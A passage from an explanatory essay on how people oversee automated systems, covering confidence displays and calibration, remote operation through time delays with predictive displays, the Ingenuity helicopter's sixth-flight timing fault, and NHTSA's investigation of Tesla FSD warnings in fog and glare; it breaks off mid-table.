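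Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested the idea in 1988 with people who monitored signals while doing a tracking task. Those with graded alarms performed better and divided their attention more appropriately than those with ordinary ones. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey found in 2014 that people complied more with graded alarms and did better on both the alarm task and a second task. Letting them check the raw data improved their responses to both kinds of alarm, but it hurt their performance on the second task only when the alarms were ordinary.

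### Matching the number instead of using it

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 students search for targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second, with an aid that displayed its confidence. This confidence was 75%, 50% or 25%, and targets were present in that share of trials. With clear images, the students' answers followed the display closely, and they reported a target in 77%, 52% and 34% of trials respectively.

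They also raised more false alarms as confidence rose. In trials with clear images and no target, they reported a target 63% of the time when the aid was 75% confident, compared with 36% without an aid. Spain and Bliss call this a form of automation bias, which is only partly fair because anyone who takes a 75% probability seriously should report a target more often and will sometimes be wrong.

More seriously, matching the displayed number is a poor way to use it. The averages for clear images imply that students were right in about 70% of trials when the aid showed 75% confidence, whereas always agreeing with it would have made them right in 75%. At 50% confidence, where the aid was no help, the image raised their accuracy to about 62%. They might have done better by examining the image mainly when the aid was unsure.

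The students also responded to the aid's reputation. Half heard that it was an advanced expert system, and the other half heard that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid stated 75% confidence, the first group reported a target in about 20 of 24 trials and the second in about 18.

### Drivers in snow and fog

People can learn a system's average accuracy without a display. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants watched videos of an automated car whose accuracy was 95%, 80% or 70%. Nobody told them the figures, but they trusted the most accurate system most. Experience is less useful when reliability changes from one minute to the next, such as when a car drives into fog. Fike, Wang and Bashir argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (2026) that people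 need to adjust their reliance when an AI system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information.

Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. Some saw seven bars that showed how able the car was to keep driving itself. These drivers took control faster than the others when they had to, although they had spent less time looking at the road, and they trusted the car less. In the same year, Johannes Beller and colleagues tested a drawing of an uncertain face that appeared on the instrument panel in unclear situations. With it, drivers had a greater margin before a collision when the automation failed, and they seemed to turn their attention to the road more in critical situations. Unlike Helldin's drivers, they trusted the automation more with the display.

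Trust ratings are a poor measure of whether such a display works, because the trust results were opposite. How drivers divide their attention matters more. Helldin's drivers could safely look away because the bars were a good guide to when they had to look back. If the bars had stayed high while snow covered the camera, looking away would have left those drivers less prepared than people with no display.

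In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues used a beating heart on a screen to show a simulated car's uncertainty in fog. The heart beat 50 times a minute when drivers could see for about a kilometre and 140 times when they could see less than about 90 m, with each extra beat per minute representing a loss of about 10 m of visibility. The screen also flashed red for half a second when the rate rose. All 34 participants had to search for shapes on a tablet while the car drove, but only some had the heart display. The automation failed once and asked the driver to take over, with 7 seconds left before a collision.

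Drivers with the heart display took over more safely and changed where they looked as the uncertainty changed. But they reported a higher workload and did worse on the tablet task. The simulator calculated the heart rate from the amount of fog, so the display could never be wrong. Drivers could also see the fog through the windscreen. A real car has to estimate how well its sensors are working, and the problem may be a dirty lens that the driver cannot see.

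The form of the display also matters. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed videos of automated driving to 280 people in one online study and 238 in another. Colour conveyed uncertainty best, and showing the car's planned path increased trust. The viewers had no car to take over, so these studies cannot show whether people would respond in time.

### More information does not always improve decisions

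In 2024, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues published a review of 17 studies of automation transparency, meaning displays that show what a system is doing and why. They found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, and no general increase in workload. Workload did rise for Kunze's drivers. A separate dashboard display adds something to monitor, whereas extra information on a screen that an operator already uses may add little workload.

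In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, people predicted others' incomes with help from an AI model. Showing the model's confidence made people's trust match the model's accuracy more closely but did not improve their decisions. The researchers suggested that people may need knowledge the model lacks in order to correct it. Remote operators in particular may lack such knowledge, because they may see only the machine's camera footage.

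Confidence displays can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In an experiment published in 2025 by Jingshu Li and colleagues, participants' confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's confidence, and the effect could persist after the AI stopped giving advice. Feedback on whether each answer was correct reduced the effect. Overseers of reliable systems rarely get such feedback, because the failures they watch for rarely happen.

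Probabilities are also easy to misjudge. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* describes earlier research in which pilots with a weather display underestimated the danger and flew through areas the display had marked for avoidance, even when it showed probabilities.

Timing is another difficulty. Taylor's team built a head-mounted display for pilots supervising software that flies a fighter aircraft in a dogfight. It showed, for example, a 75% chance of winning within 30 seconds. The pilots found it useful to have a simpler indicator of whether they were attacking or defending. The win estimate was hard to compute and had to be reliable to be useful. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display down. But slowing a display makes it lag. If it averages the last 5 seconds and confidence suddenly drops from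 90% to 30%, it still shows 60% after 2.5 seconds, and Kunze's drivers had only 7 seconds in total.

### When the confidence figure is wrong

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so 90% of the detections shown with 90% confidence should be correct. The following invented figures are for a camera system that makes 100 detections in clear air and 100 in fog, with the same confidence in both.

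| Confidence shown | Detections | Correct in clear air | Correct in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 39 (65%) |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 20 (50%) |

The expected calibration error, a common measure, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of detections. It is zero in clear air, where the system is perfectly calibrated, but 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 10 = 19 percentage points in fog. An overseer who learned to rely on the display in clear air would have no warning that the confidence it shows is less reliable in fog.

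A useful display must be calibrated, but its confidence must also differ between correct and incorrect detections, a property that researchers on trust call resolution. A system that showed 78% for every detection in clear air would be calibrated, because 78 of the 100 are correct, but the overseer could not use that figure to decide which detections to check. McGuirl and Sarter's first group had a figure of this kind.

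US pilots use weather maps that show where ice is likely. According to the magazine Twin & Turbine, an older version of these maps showed icing "potential" with values up to 95, but these were not true probabilities. When the developers calibrated the maps, they could not justify any probability above 75%. A pilot used to the old scale would have to learn that 75% was now the strongest warning.

The forecast maps can also mislead pilots because their probabilities generally fall with each step into the future, and a 12-hour forecast rarely exceeds 45%. Twin & Turbine explains that the drop usually reflects greater uncertainty about where the ice will be, although it may look as though the ice will disappear. A low figure can therefore mean either that ice is unlikely or that the information is too old to judge by. An overseer needs to know which, because only the second calls for fresh data.

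Researchers have repeatedly found that learned perception becomes less well calibrated in unfamiliar conditions. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident even on images like those they had learned from. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on images distorted by effects such as blur and noise. As the distortion increased, accuracy fell and calibration got worse. Adjusting the networks' confidence using ordinary images did not reliably fix calibration on distorted ones. Of the methods tested, combining several separately trained networks worked best. Matthias Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that some newer designs were better calibrated and stayed better calibrated in unfamiliar conditions. However, designers can measure calibration only in the conditions they test.

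People are poor at noticing bad calibration for themselves. In a 2024 study, Li and colleagues gave participants an AI adviser whose confidence was too high or too low. The participants had trouble detecting this, and their decisions suffered. In a second experiment, they told participants how well calibrated the adviser was. Participants then spotted the problem but relied too little on the poorly calibrated adviser, so their decisions were no better overall.

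A failed sensor is harder still, because the network usually calculates its confidence from the same measurements as its answer. Software that accepted the false height on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 could have been highly confident that the aircraft was on the ground. Similarly, if ice blocked the airspeed probes, as it did on Air France flight 447, a detector that judges ice from the aircraft's performance could wrongly report ice on the wing because of the false speed, and its confidence might not fall. Designers can reduce this risk with a separate check on the sensors, such as Tesla's degradation detection for cameras, although that check can fail too.

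Software updates can also make a confidence figure outdated. Richard and colleagues point out that operators need a defined performance baseline to calibrate their reliance on an AI agent. If an update makes the agent more accurate in some tasks and less accurate in others, the old figures no longer describe it, and operators have to relearn when to trust it.

### Confidence, evidence or the state of the sensor

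A single confidence figure is quick to read, but it does not show what has gone wrong. In *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025) list errors that combine when a small drone locates an object on the ground. The drone's GPS position may be off by 1 to 3 m, the camera may point in a slightly wrong direction, and the stored terrain may lack a ridge. If these cause independent errors of 3, 4 and 12 m in the object's position, the combined error is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 m. An operator who sees only "13 m" might wait for a better GPS fix, which would barely help. One who sees that the terrain data cause most of the error can send the drone to look from another angle.

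Showing the sensor's state also protects against an overconfident network, because an alert that one airspeed probe disagrees with the others does not depend on the network's confidence estimate. But the alert should also name the functions that rely on the sensor, since the crew of flight 1951 did not know which ones did.

Raw evidence gives the overseer the best chance of catching an error that the system has not recognised, if the evidence is sound and there is time to examine it. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, pilots tried two prototype aids for choosing where to divert. They did not want to work out how far to trust a system during an emergency, and they seemed to prefer the aid that unobtrusively pointed out relevant facts during the flight to the one that ranked the options at the moment of decision. These were early reactions to unfinished designs, but they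 are consistent with the limits on pilots' time, since a pilot can study evidence during the cruise that would be useless 15 seconds before impact.

When time is short, a low confidence figure is most useful if the pilot already knows what to do about it. Aviation Week's *Instruction Needed For Tail Plane Icing, Part 2* advises pilots who cannot tell whether the wing or the tail is close to stalling to neither push nor pull on the controls, to return extended flaps to the approach position, and to add power if possible. Retracting the flaps may make the aircraft lose height if the problem is in the wing. If an icing display's confidence dropped to 50%, it could show these steps instead of a recovery that is as likely to be wrong as right.

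## Operating a machine through a time delay

The pilots in the icing experiments had to judge whether an aid was right. A remote operator may have accurate information about a machine and still make mistakes because the information is old. A radio signal takes about 2.56 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator on Earth steering a rover there must wait at least that long to see the effect of a command. Relays and processing add to the delay. Delays over links on Earth are usually shorter, but the machines often move much faster.

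### Move and wait

In the early 1960s, William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had people operate a simple mechanical hand through a time delay. The hand could only move in two directions and grasp. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reports that most operators worked out the same strategy on their own. They made a movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one. This strategy became known as "move and wait".

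Suppose a task needs eight moves of 2 seconds each. Without a delay it takes 8 × 2 = 16 seconds. If the operator has to wait 3 seconds after each move, it takes 8 × (2 + 3) = 40 seconds. More generally,

T = T₀ + N × d,

where T₀ is the time the task takes without a delay, N is the number of waits and d is the delay for a full round trip. Ferrell could predict completion times accurately from data taken without any delay, which suggests that the delay mainly added waiting and left the movements themselves much the same.

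An operator can save time by making fewer, longer moves. In the example, four moves of 4 seconds would take 28 seconds. But the operator gets no feedback during each move, so a longer move lets a mistake grow further before anyone sees it. This limits how much time an operator can save when the task requires precision.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether Ferrell's findings held for a more capable arm, which could move in three directions and turn about three axes. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate over a peg while watching on a television screen. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running the videotape at 7.5 inches a second from one recorder to another 26.25 inches away.

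Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay most affected the final positioning, which needed the most precision. The study had only three subjects, but the pattern agrees with Ferrell's. In preliminary trials, long and complicated tasks had tired people so much that Black chose simpler ones. That is a practical drawback, since repairs on a real spacecraft can be long and complicated.

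### Why continuous steering overcorrects

Move and wait works only if the machine can stop safely and its surroundings don't change while the operator waits. A remote driver in traffic cannot stop after every turn of the wheel. But people who keep steering through a delay tend to overcorrect, because they keep correcting an error that has already disappeared.

Suppose a rover is 1 m to the left of its intended line, and the operator moves it right at 0.5 m/s until the picture shows it on the line. The rover reaches the line after 2 seconds, but with a 3-second delay the operator sees this only after 5 seconds, when the rover is already 1.5 m past the line. The operator then steers left and overshoots by 1.5 m on that side. The rover will keep swinging 1.5 m to either side of the line, which is further off than the 1 m it started with. A delay of 0.3 seconds would reduce the overshoot to 15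 cm.

A more careful operator would slow down as the error shrank. If the rover's sideways speed is k times the error the operator sees, and the picture is d seconds old, the outcome depends on the product k × d. When the product is below about 0.37 (1/e), the rover settles on the line without overshooting. Between 0.37 and about 1.57 (π/2), it swings across the line but eventually settles. Above 1.57, the swings grow. An operator who moves the rover at 1 m/s for every metre of visible error will not overshoot with a 0.3-second delay, but with a 2.56-second delay the same rule produces growing swings. To avoid any overshoot at the longer delay, the operator would have to move the rover about seven times more slowly for the same visible error.

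Real operators are less regular than this and can learn to anticipate, but they still do worse with a delay than without one. *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a delay of about 300 milliseconds increased errors and mental effort.

### Drawing where the machine should be

A predictive display is meant to remove the need to wait. The computer takes the machine's last known state from the latest picture or position report, then looks up the commands the operator has sent whose effects are not yet visible. It uses a model of how the machine moves to calculate where those commands should have taken the machine, and draws the result over the delayed picture. The operator steers the drawing, which responds immediately.

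For a rover with a driven wheel on each side, the forward speed is v = (vL + vR) / 2 and the rate of turn is ω = (vR − vL) / w, where vL and vR are the wheel speeds and w is the distance between the wheels. Suppose the wheels are 0.4 m apart and, since the last picture, the operator has run the left wheel at 0.15 m/s and the right at 0.25 m/s for 2 seconds. The forward speed is then 0.2 m/s and the rate of turn is 0.25 radians a second. The display draws the rover 38 cm ahead of where the picture shows it and 10 cm to the left, pointing 29 degrees further left.

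Some displays predict where the machine will be slightly in the future. In the method Sheridan (1984) describes, the computer draws the machine where it will be when the latest command reaches it, which is also where the video will show it after a full round-trip delay. The operator can check the prediction by stopping and waiting that long, after which the drawing and the video should line up. If they do not, either the model is wrong or something has blocked the machine.

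Sheridan reports that the technique worked well with delays of 1 to 3 seconds, but gives the reduction in completion times as "50-150 percent". This can't be right as written, since a 100% reduction would mean the task took no time.

Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990), in *The phantom robot*, applied the idea to a robot arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). They overlaid a realistic computer image of the arm on the camera's view of the real one. This phantom responded to the operator immediately, and the real arm followed after the delay. In a preliminary test with a simple tapping task and a long delay, the display significantly improved performance while the arm was moving freely. This result does not cover contact, when the arm's movement also depends on what it touches. They also concluded that tasks in three dimensions would need either two views or a stereoscopic picture, because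 a phantom that appears to touch an object in one flat image may be in front of it.

Kim, Schenker and colleagues (1993), in *Advanced operator interface design with preview/predictive displays*, describe a later demonstration that used more cameras. An operator at JPL controlled an arm at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, on the other side of the United States, to rehearse replacing a spacecraft module. The delay varied and reached several seconds, but with four camera views the operator could align a tool to within about 5 mm. It helped that the module stayed still in its mounting, so delayed images still showed its correct position.

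### Four displays for a delayed rover

Cardinaels and colleagues studied what information a predictive display should contain. They had 24 people who were new to controlling robots remotely drive a simulated rover over lunar terrain with a constant round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds. Each person used four displays in varying order and had up to 300 seconds to reach a target with each.

The simplest display was the delayed video alone. A second added timelines showing when each command would take effect. A third drew the rover's predicted path on the ground, assuming no wheel slip. The fourth drew a cone around that path to show how far slopes, slipping wheels and other disturbances could push the rover off it in the worst case. In the table, a pause is a gap of at least 2.56 seconds between commands and counts as move and wait.

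| Display | Mean time | Mean number of pauses | Mental demand (0–20) | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video only | 198.5 s | 7.8 | 13.2 | 2 of 24 |
| Command timelines | 204.2 s | 12.1 | 12.1 | 4 of 24 |
| Predicted path | 138.3 s | 3.7 | 7.3 | 0 of 24 |
| Path with worst-case cone | 184.8 s | 6.7 | 9.3 | 2 of 24 |

The predicted path cut the average time by 30% and nearly halved the reported mental demand. The timelines made no measurable difference. People who knew when a turn would begin still had to work out where the rover would end up, and several said this took effort.

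Cardinaels and colleagues conclude that the number of pauses determined how long people took, and estimate that each pause added about 4 seconds. But people made only about four fewer pauses with the predicted path than with the video alone, which would explain about 16 of the 60 seconds saved. Shorter hesitations and fewer steering mistakes probably account for much of the rest.

The cone lowered mental demand compared with the video alone but did not reliably save time. Some people found it too wide to steer by, and one said they mainly looked at its middle. These results are a reason for caution about adding a circle of uncertainty to a position display, although such a circle might have helped on the Royal Majesty. A navigator uses the circle to decide whether to check the position, while a driver needs a line to follow. A driver's display might therefore draw the line prominently and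 show the cone only when an obstacle lies inside it.

The experiment also favoured the simple line in some ways. Cliffs and boundaries kept the rover on its route, so Cardinaels and colleagues did not measure how accurately people drove. If the line made people overconfident on slippery ground, their times might not show it. The simulator also gave the display the rover's exact position to start from, whereas a real system would have to estimate it.

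### Delays that keep changing

On a mobile network, the delay can change from one moment to the next. Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024), in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, cite earlier research showing that delayed video makes remote drivers steer too much or too little, and that people find changing delays hard to manage. If the delay varies between 200 and 500 milliseconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) covers 2 to 5 m during the delay, so the driver cannot learn a single rule for how early to turn.

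One remedy is to hold back every picture until it is 500 milliseconds old. This makes the delay constant, but it also makes most pictures older than they need to be. Cardinaels and colleagues justify their fixed delay in the same way, arguing that a system can treat the longest delay in a known range as the delay for everything.

Experiments disagree about how much a varying delay harms remote driving. Ruilin Liu and colleagues tested a scaled-down remote-driving system in 2017 with delays typical of 4G mobile networks. They found that variation in the delay caused more trouble than its length, and that rearranging the video frames to play more smoothly helped. In a simulator study of 28 people that Stefan Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019, a delay of about 300 milliseconds made driving worse, but a varying delay did not consistently do so. The vehicles and the patterns of delay differed,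 so both findings may be right. It would be risky to assume from either study that a particular network is safe for remote driving.

A predictive display can handle a varying delay without holding pictures back if each picture has an accurate time stamp. The computer calculates forward from the moment the camera took the picture. If it uses a delay of 350 milliseconds when the real delay is 500, it will draw a car travelling at 10 m/s at a point 1.5 m behind its true position.

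Remote drivers must also allow for losing the link altogether. *Far Out* (Graf, 2024) proposes a "predictive corridor", which shows a remote driver both the car's predicted position and the area it will travel through if the network fails. Suppose a car at 10 m/s takes half a second to recognise that the link has gone and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 5 m before braking and 12.5 m while braking. A driver who can see that 17.5 m stretch can wait to enter a crossing until there is room to clear it.

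### The pedestrian has moved too

The calculation works for the operator's own vehicle because the computer has a record of the commands, but it has no record of what a pedestrian has decided to do. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 75 cm during a half-second delay and 4.5 m during a 3-second one, which is more than the width of most traffic lanes. The display could show where people would be if they kept walking at the same speed in the same direction, but it would show the wrong position for a child who turned towards the road after the camera took the picture.

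A predictive display may make the scene look safer than it is if it draws the car's present position over an old picture of the street. The car may appear to have passed behind a pedestrian who has since stepped back. A designer could draw a growing zone around each person to show how far they could have walked, but with a 3-second delay the zones would cover much of an ordinary street.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether highlighting helps remote operators notice hazards. They showed 37 people short videos of real streets at a remote-driving station, some with boxes around people or objects that might become dangerous. Participants rated the task easier with the boxes and were more likely to identify the hazard. But six participants found boxes around objects misleading, such as one around a toy car lying between parked vehicles, which was meant to hint that a child might be near.

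Nobody drove a vehicle in the study, and the researchers did not vary the delay, so it can't show how well the boxes work on a delayed picture. A box on a delayed picture marks where the pedestrian was, and its crisp outline could make that position look more certain than it is. The safest response to a long delay in a busy street is to drive slowly or not to drive remotely at all. Vehicles have crashed under remote driving, but it is impossible to tell from a crash alone how much the delay contributed.

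### Sending goals instead of steering

Engineers can avoid much of the problem by leaving fast corrections to the machine. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) distinguishes direct, shared and supervisory control. Under direct control, the operator commands every movement. Under shared control, the operator steers, but the machine does some things itself, such as stopping before it hits something. Under supervisory control, the operator sends a goal and some limits, and the machine chooses its own movements.

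A supervisor might tell a lunar rover to drive to a rock 20 m away, keep its speed below 0.1 m/s, and stop if it tilts by more than 15 degrees. The rover measures its tilt and wheel speeds many times a second and corrects them immediately. The supervisor's picture is several seconds old, but this matters little because the rock has not moved.

The limits have to cover anything that could go wrong faster than the supervisor can respond. If the rover starts sliding at 0.2 m/s towards a ledge 1 m away, it will go over in 5 seconds. According to Cardinaels and colleagues, the round-trip delay for NASA's VIPER lunar rover is expected to be 6 to 10 seconds. With that delay, no command from Earth could save the rover, even if the supervisor reacted instantly, but an onboard tilt or slip limit might.

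Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, who had worked together at MIT, proposed supervisory control in 1967 as a way around the delay. Two experiments that Jason Luck and colleagues published in 2006 support the idea. People controlled a ground robot at four levels of automation, from direct steering to full autonomy. With more automation, they finished faster and made fewer errors, and the delay harmed their performance less.

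Supervisory control also has drawbacks. The out-of-the-loop problem returns when the rover stops and needs an operator's help. Goals can go stale, as when a machine has been told to wait behind a parked van that has since driven off. The machine also relies entirely on its own sensors for the corrections it now makes alone, as JPL engineers discovered with a helicopter on Mars.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight

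The small helicopter Ingenuity travelled to Mars with NASA's Perseverance rover and first flew in April 2021. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. Ingenuity's sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, lasted less than two and a half minutes. The helicopter would have landed or crashed before its engineers received any sign of trouble, let alone sent a reply, so they gave it a route beforehand. It was to climb to 10 m, fly 150 m southwest at 4 m/s, fly 15 m south while taking pictures, and then fly 50 m northeast and land.

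NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by Ingenuity's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains how the helicopter tracked its movement. An inertial measurement unit measured acceleration and rotation, and software added these up to estimate position, speed and tilt. The control system reacted to the estimates 500 times a second. Small measurement errors accumulate in these estimates. If the unit overstated acceleration by a constant 0.01 m/s², the estimated position would be half a metre off after 10 seconds and 50 m off after 100.

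A camera pointing at the ground took 30 time-stamped pictures a second. For each picture, the software calculated where rocks and ripples in the sand should have appeared when it was taken, and used the difference from where they did appear to correct its estimates. Like a predictive display, the method can use a slightly old picture as long as the software has its exact age.

About 54 seconds into the flight, a fault in image delivery lost one picture. That loss alone would have done little harm, but every later picture arrived with the wrong time stamp, so the software compared each one with a prediction for the wrong moment. It mistook the mismatch for an error in its own estimates and corrected them.

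NASA does not give the size of the timing error, but even a tiny one would matter. If each picture carried the time of the one next to it, the error would be a thirtieth of a second. At 4 m/s, the helicopter moves 13 cm in that time. If it is also tilting at 20 degrees a second, its angle changes by about 0.7 degrees, which at a height of 10 m shifts the centre of the camera's view by another 12 cm on the ground. The control system would tilt the helicopter to correct these false shifts, and each tilt would produce new ones. A person steering through a delay can overcorrect in a similar way, but here the software was working with the wrong delay.

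Ingenuity began to speed up, slow down and tilt back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked. This continued for the rest of the flight. It still landed safely within about 5 m of its target.

NASA gives two main reasons for the helicopter's survival. The first is that its controls had a generous stability margin, meaning that they could tolerate large errors, including timing errors, before the helicopter became uncontrollable. The rotors, motors and power supply also had enough in reserve to carry out the violent corrections. The second is that the software never used the camera in the last part of the descent. The engineers had chosen this to keep the estimates smooth just before touchdown, not with this fault in mind. Once the software stopped using the wrongly timed pictures, the helicopter stopped swinging, levelled out and touched down at its normal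 speed.

Ignoring the camera worked because the final descent was short. Over a whole flight, the inertial unit's errors would have built up until the helicopter could no longer navigate. A system that discards a suspect sensor therefore needs an estimate of how long it can operate without that sensor.

No human could intervene during the flight, so oversight consisted of what the engineers did before and after it. Beforehand, they had to allow for kinds of error they could not fully list. Afterwards, they used the recorded data to find the fault in the time stamps, which they had to fix before it could recur. They could do this because the helicopter had survived and could send back its data.

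Ingenuity's 72nd and last flight, in January 2024, was a brief vertical hop to 12 m. Contact broke off as the helicopter reached the ground. NASA later reported that contact resumed the next day, but the pictures that revealed severe damage to the rotor blades did not arrive until six days after the flight. The investigators think the most likely cause was ground with too little texture for the camera to follow. Without anything to track in the pictures, the navigation would fail even if the time stamps were perfect. Engineers on Earth can learn from such a failure, but they can apply the lesson only to the next aircraft.

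### Which kind of control for which delay

A person can usually steer a slow machine directly when the delay is at most a few hundred milliseconds. With a 300-millisecond delay, a rover moving at 0.1 m/s is 3 cm ahead of where the picture shows it, and a car at 30 m/s is 9 m ahead. Some people already drive worse with a delay of around 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver needs to go slower, and the vehicle should be able to brake for obstacles by itself.

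Move and wait works for delays of a few seconds, provided that the machine can stop safely, and a predicted path can make the work faster and less tiring. Cardinaels and colleagues describe 2 to 10 seconds as the range in which direct control becomes fragile and people increasingly need prediction or supervisory control. For a fast machine, or one with people moving around it, supervisory control is better well before the delay reaches 2 seconds. With delays of minutes, the machine must handle every urgent problem alone, and the overseer can only set its goals and limits and examine the results.

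The evidence for predictive displays is weakest in the conditions where road vehicles would need them. The lunar terrain and the tapping task contained nothing that moved on its own, and Cardinaels and colleagues tested only beginners, at one constant delay, and did not measure how far the drivers strayed from the path. A convincing road test would vary the delay, include pedestrians who change direction, and measure path error, speed and workload together. Without all three measures, a display could appear to help only because drivers trusted the predicted view and drove faster.

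## Tesla's warnings to drivers when its cameras cannot see

A driver supervising a car may see the road well enough and not realise that the car's cameras are dazzled or fogged, whereas a remote operator working with a delay knows that the picture is old. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether Tesla's cars detect when their cameras cannot see well and warn the driver in time.

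The system under investigation is Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on streets and motorways. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla calls it a "partial automation system" in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). The driver must watch the road constantly and take over whenever necessary. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the number of paying customers at 1.7 million in December 2026.

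Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching to cameras alone, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it also turned off the radar in older cars. During the switch, Tesla added degradation detection, software meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver.

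FSD watches the road only through cameras, so this check largely depends on the sensors it is checking, as the position alarm on the Royal Majesty did. It is more likely to detect a failure than that alarm was, because a dazzled camera often produces a recognisably white or washed-out picture. Thin fog is harder to recognise. Nearby lane markings may still look sharp when a lorry 100 m ahead has disappeared, and the grey patch that hides the lorry can look much like empty road.

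### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

The fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. CBT News reports that the Tesla struck a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her vehicle after a rear-end collision. The Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare and has not faced charges. Tesla reported the crash to the regulator seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day.

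On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). By then it had identified nine crashes, and the death count was still one. In its opening document for the new stage (2026), NHTSA estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA also narrowed its allegation. In 2024 it described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility, which covers everything the car does. In 2026 it alleged that the degradation detection system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Tesla could in principle address this with better warnings, without improving how the car drives in fog.

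NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the system either missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. NHTSA adds that "in each of these crashes" FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This may refer only to the further crashes, which NHTSA describes in the preceding sentence, and not to all nine.

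These are the regulator's conclusions about individual crashes, and it has not yet found that the cars have a safety defect. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step, after which NHTSA can close the case or seek a recall.

Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The nine cases are all crashes and would not include a drive on which a warning came in time, so three in nine isn't the update's success rate. But Tesla's analysis gives no reason to think that the update would have helped in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

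The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Nobody can yet turn the count into a crash rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the distance its cars have covered each month, by driving mode and model, but not for the distance covered in fog or glare, which a fair comparison would need.

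### Under two seconds to an obstacle

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how much time passes between an obscurity first coming into view and the system recognising it, between recognition and the alert to the driver, and between the alert and the system disengaging. It also asked how long the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and whether the car slows, brakes or steers before it hands control to the driver.

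Tesla's figures for these intervals are not public, but an example shows how little time is available for all of them together. A car travelling at 31 m/s (112 km/h) in fog that limits visibility to 60 m would reach a stationary lorry 1.9 seconds after the lorry came into view. Braking to a stop at 6 m/s² would take 80 m, so even if the brakes came on at once, the car would hit the lorry at about 56 km/h. At this speed, an alert issued only when the lorry appears is too late to prevent the collision, however quickly the driver reacts.

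Drivers often need a few seconds to take over. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request until the driver first steers or brakes. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed 25 studies in 2017 and found an average of about 3 seconds. In their own simulator experiment, 26 drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

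Bad weather seems to make takeovers worse. In a 2018 simulator study by Shuo Li and colleagues, 76 drivers took over in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Snow and fog in particular led to slower takeovers and worse driving afterwards. Glare is harder to test in a laboratory because an ordinary simulator screen is far dimmer than the sun.

These figures don't apply directly to FSD. Most of the experiments tested cars that let people look away from the road, whereas a Tesla driver is supposed to be watching it and so should respond faster. But the experiments usually gave drivers a clear request, while in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the request came late or not at all.

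The outcome looks better if the system recognises the fog from a distance. Suppose the fog bank is visible from 300 m away and the lorry is 100 m inside it. The system issues an alert half a second after it recognises the fog, and the car keeps its speed until the driver takes control 2.7 seconds after the alert.

| Time since the fog came into view | System recognises fog early | System recognises fog on entering it |
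|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 2.0 s | 9.7 s |
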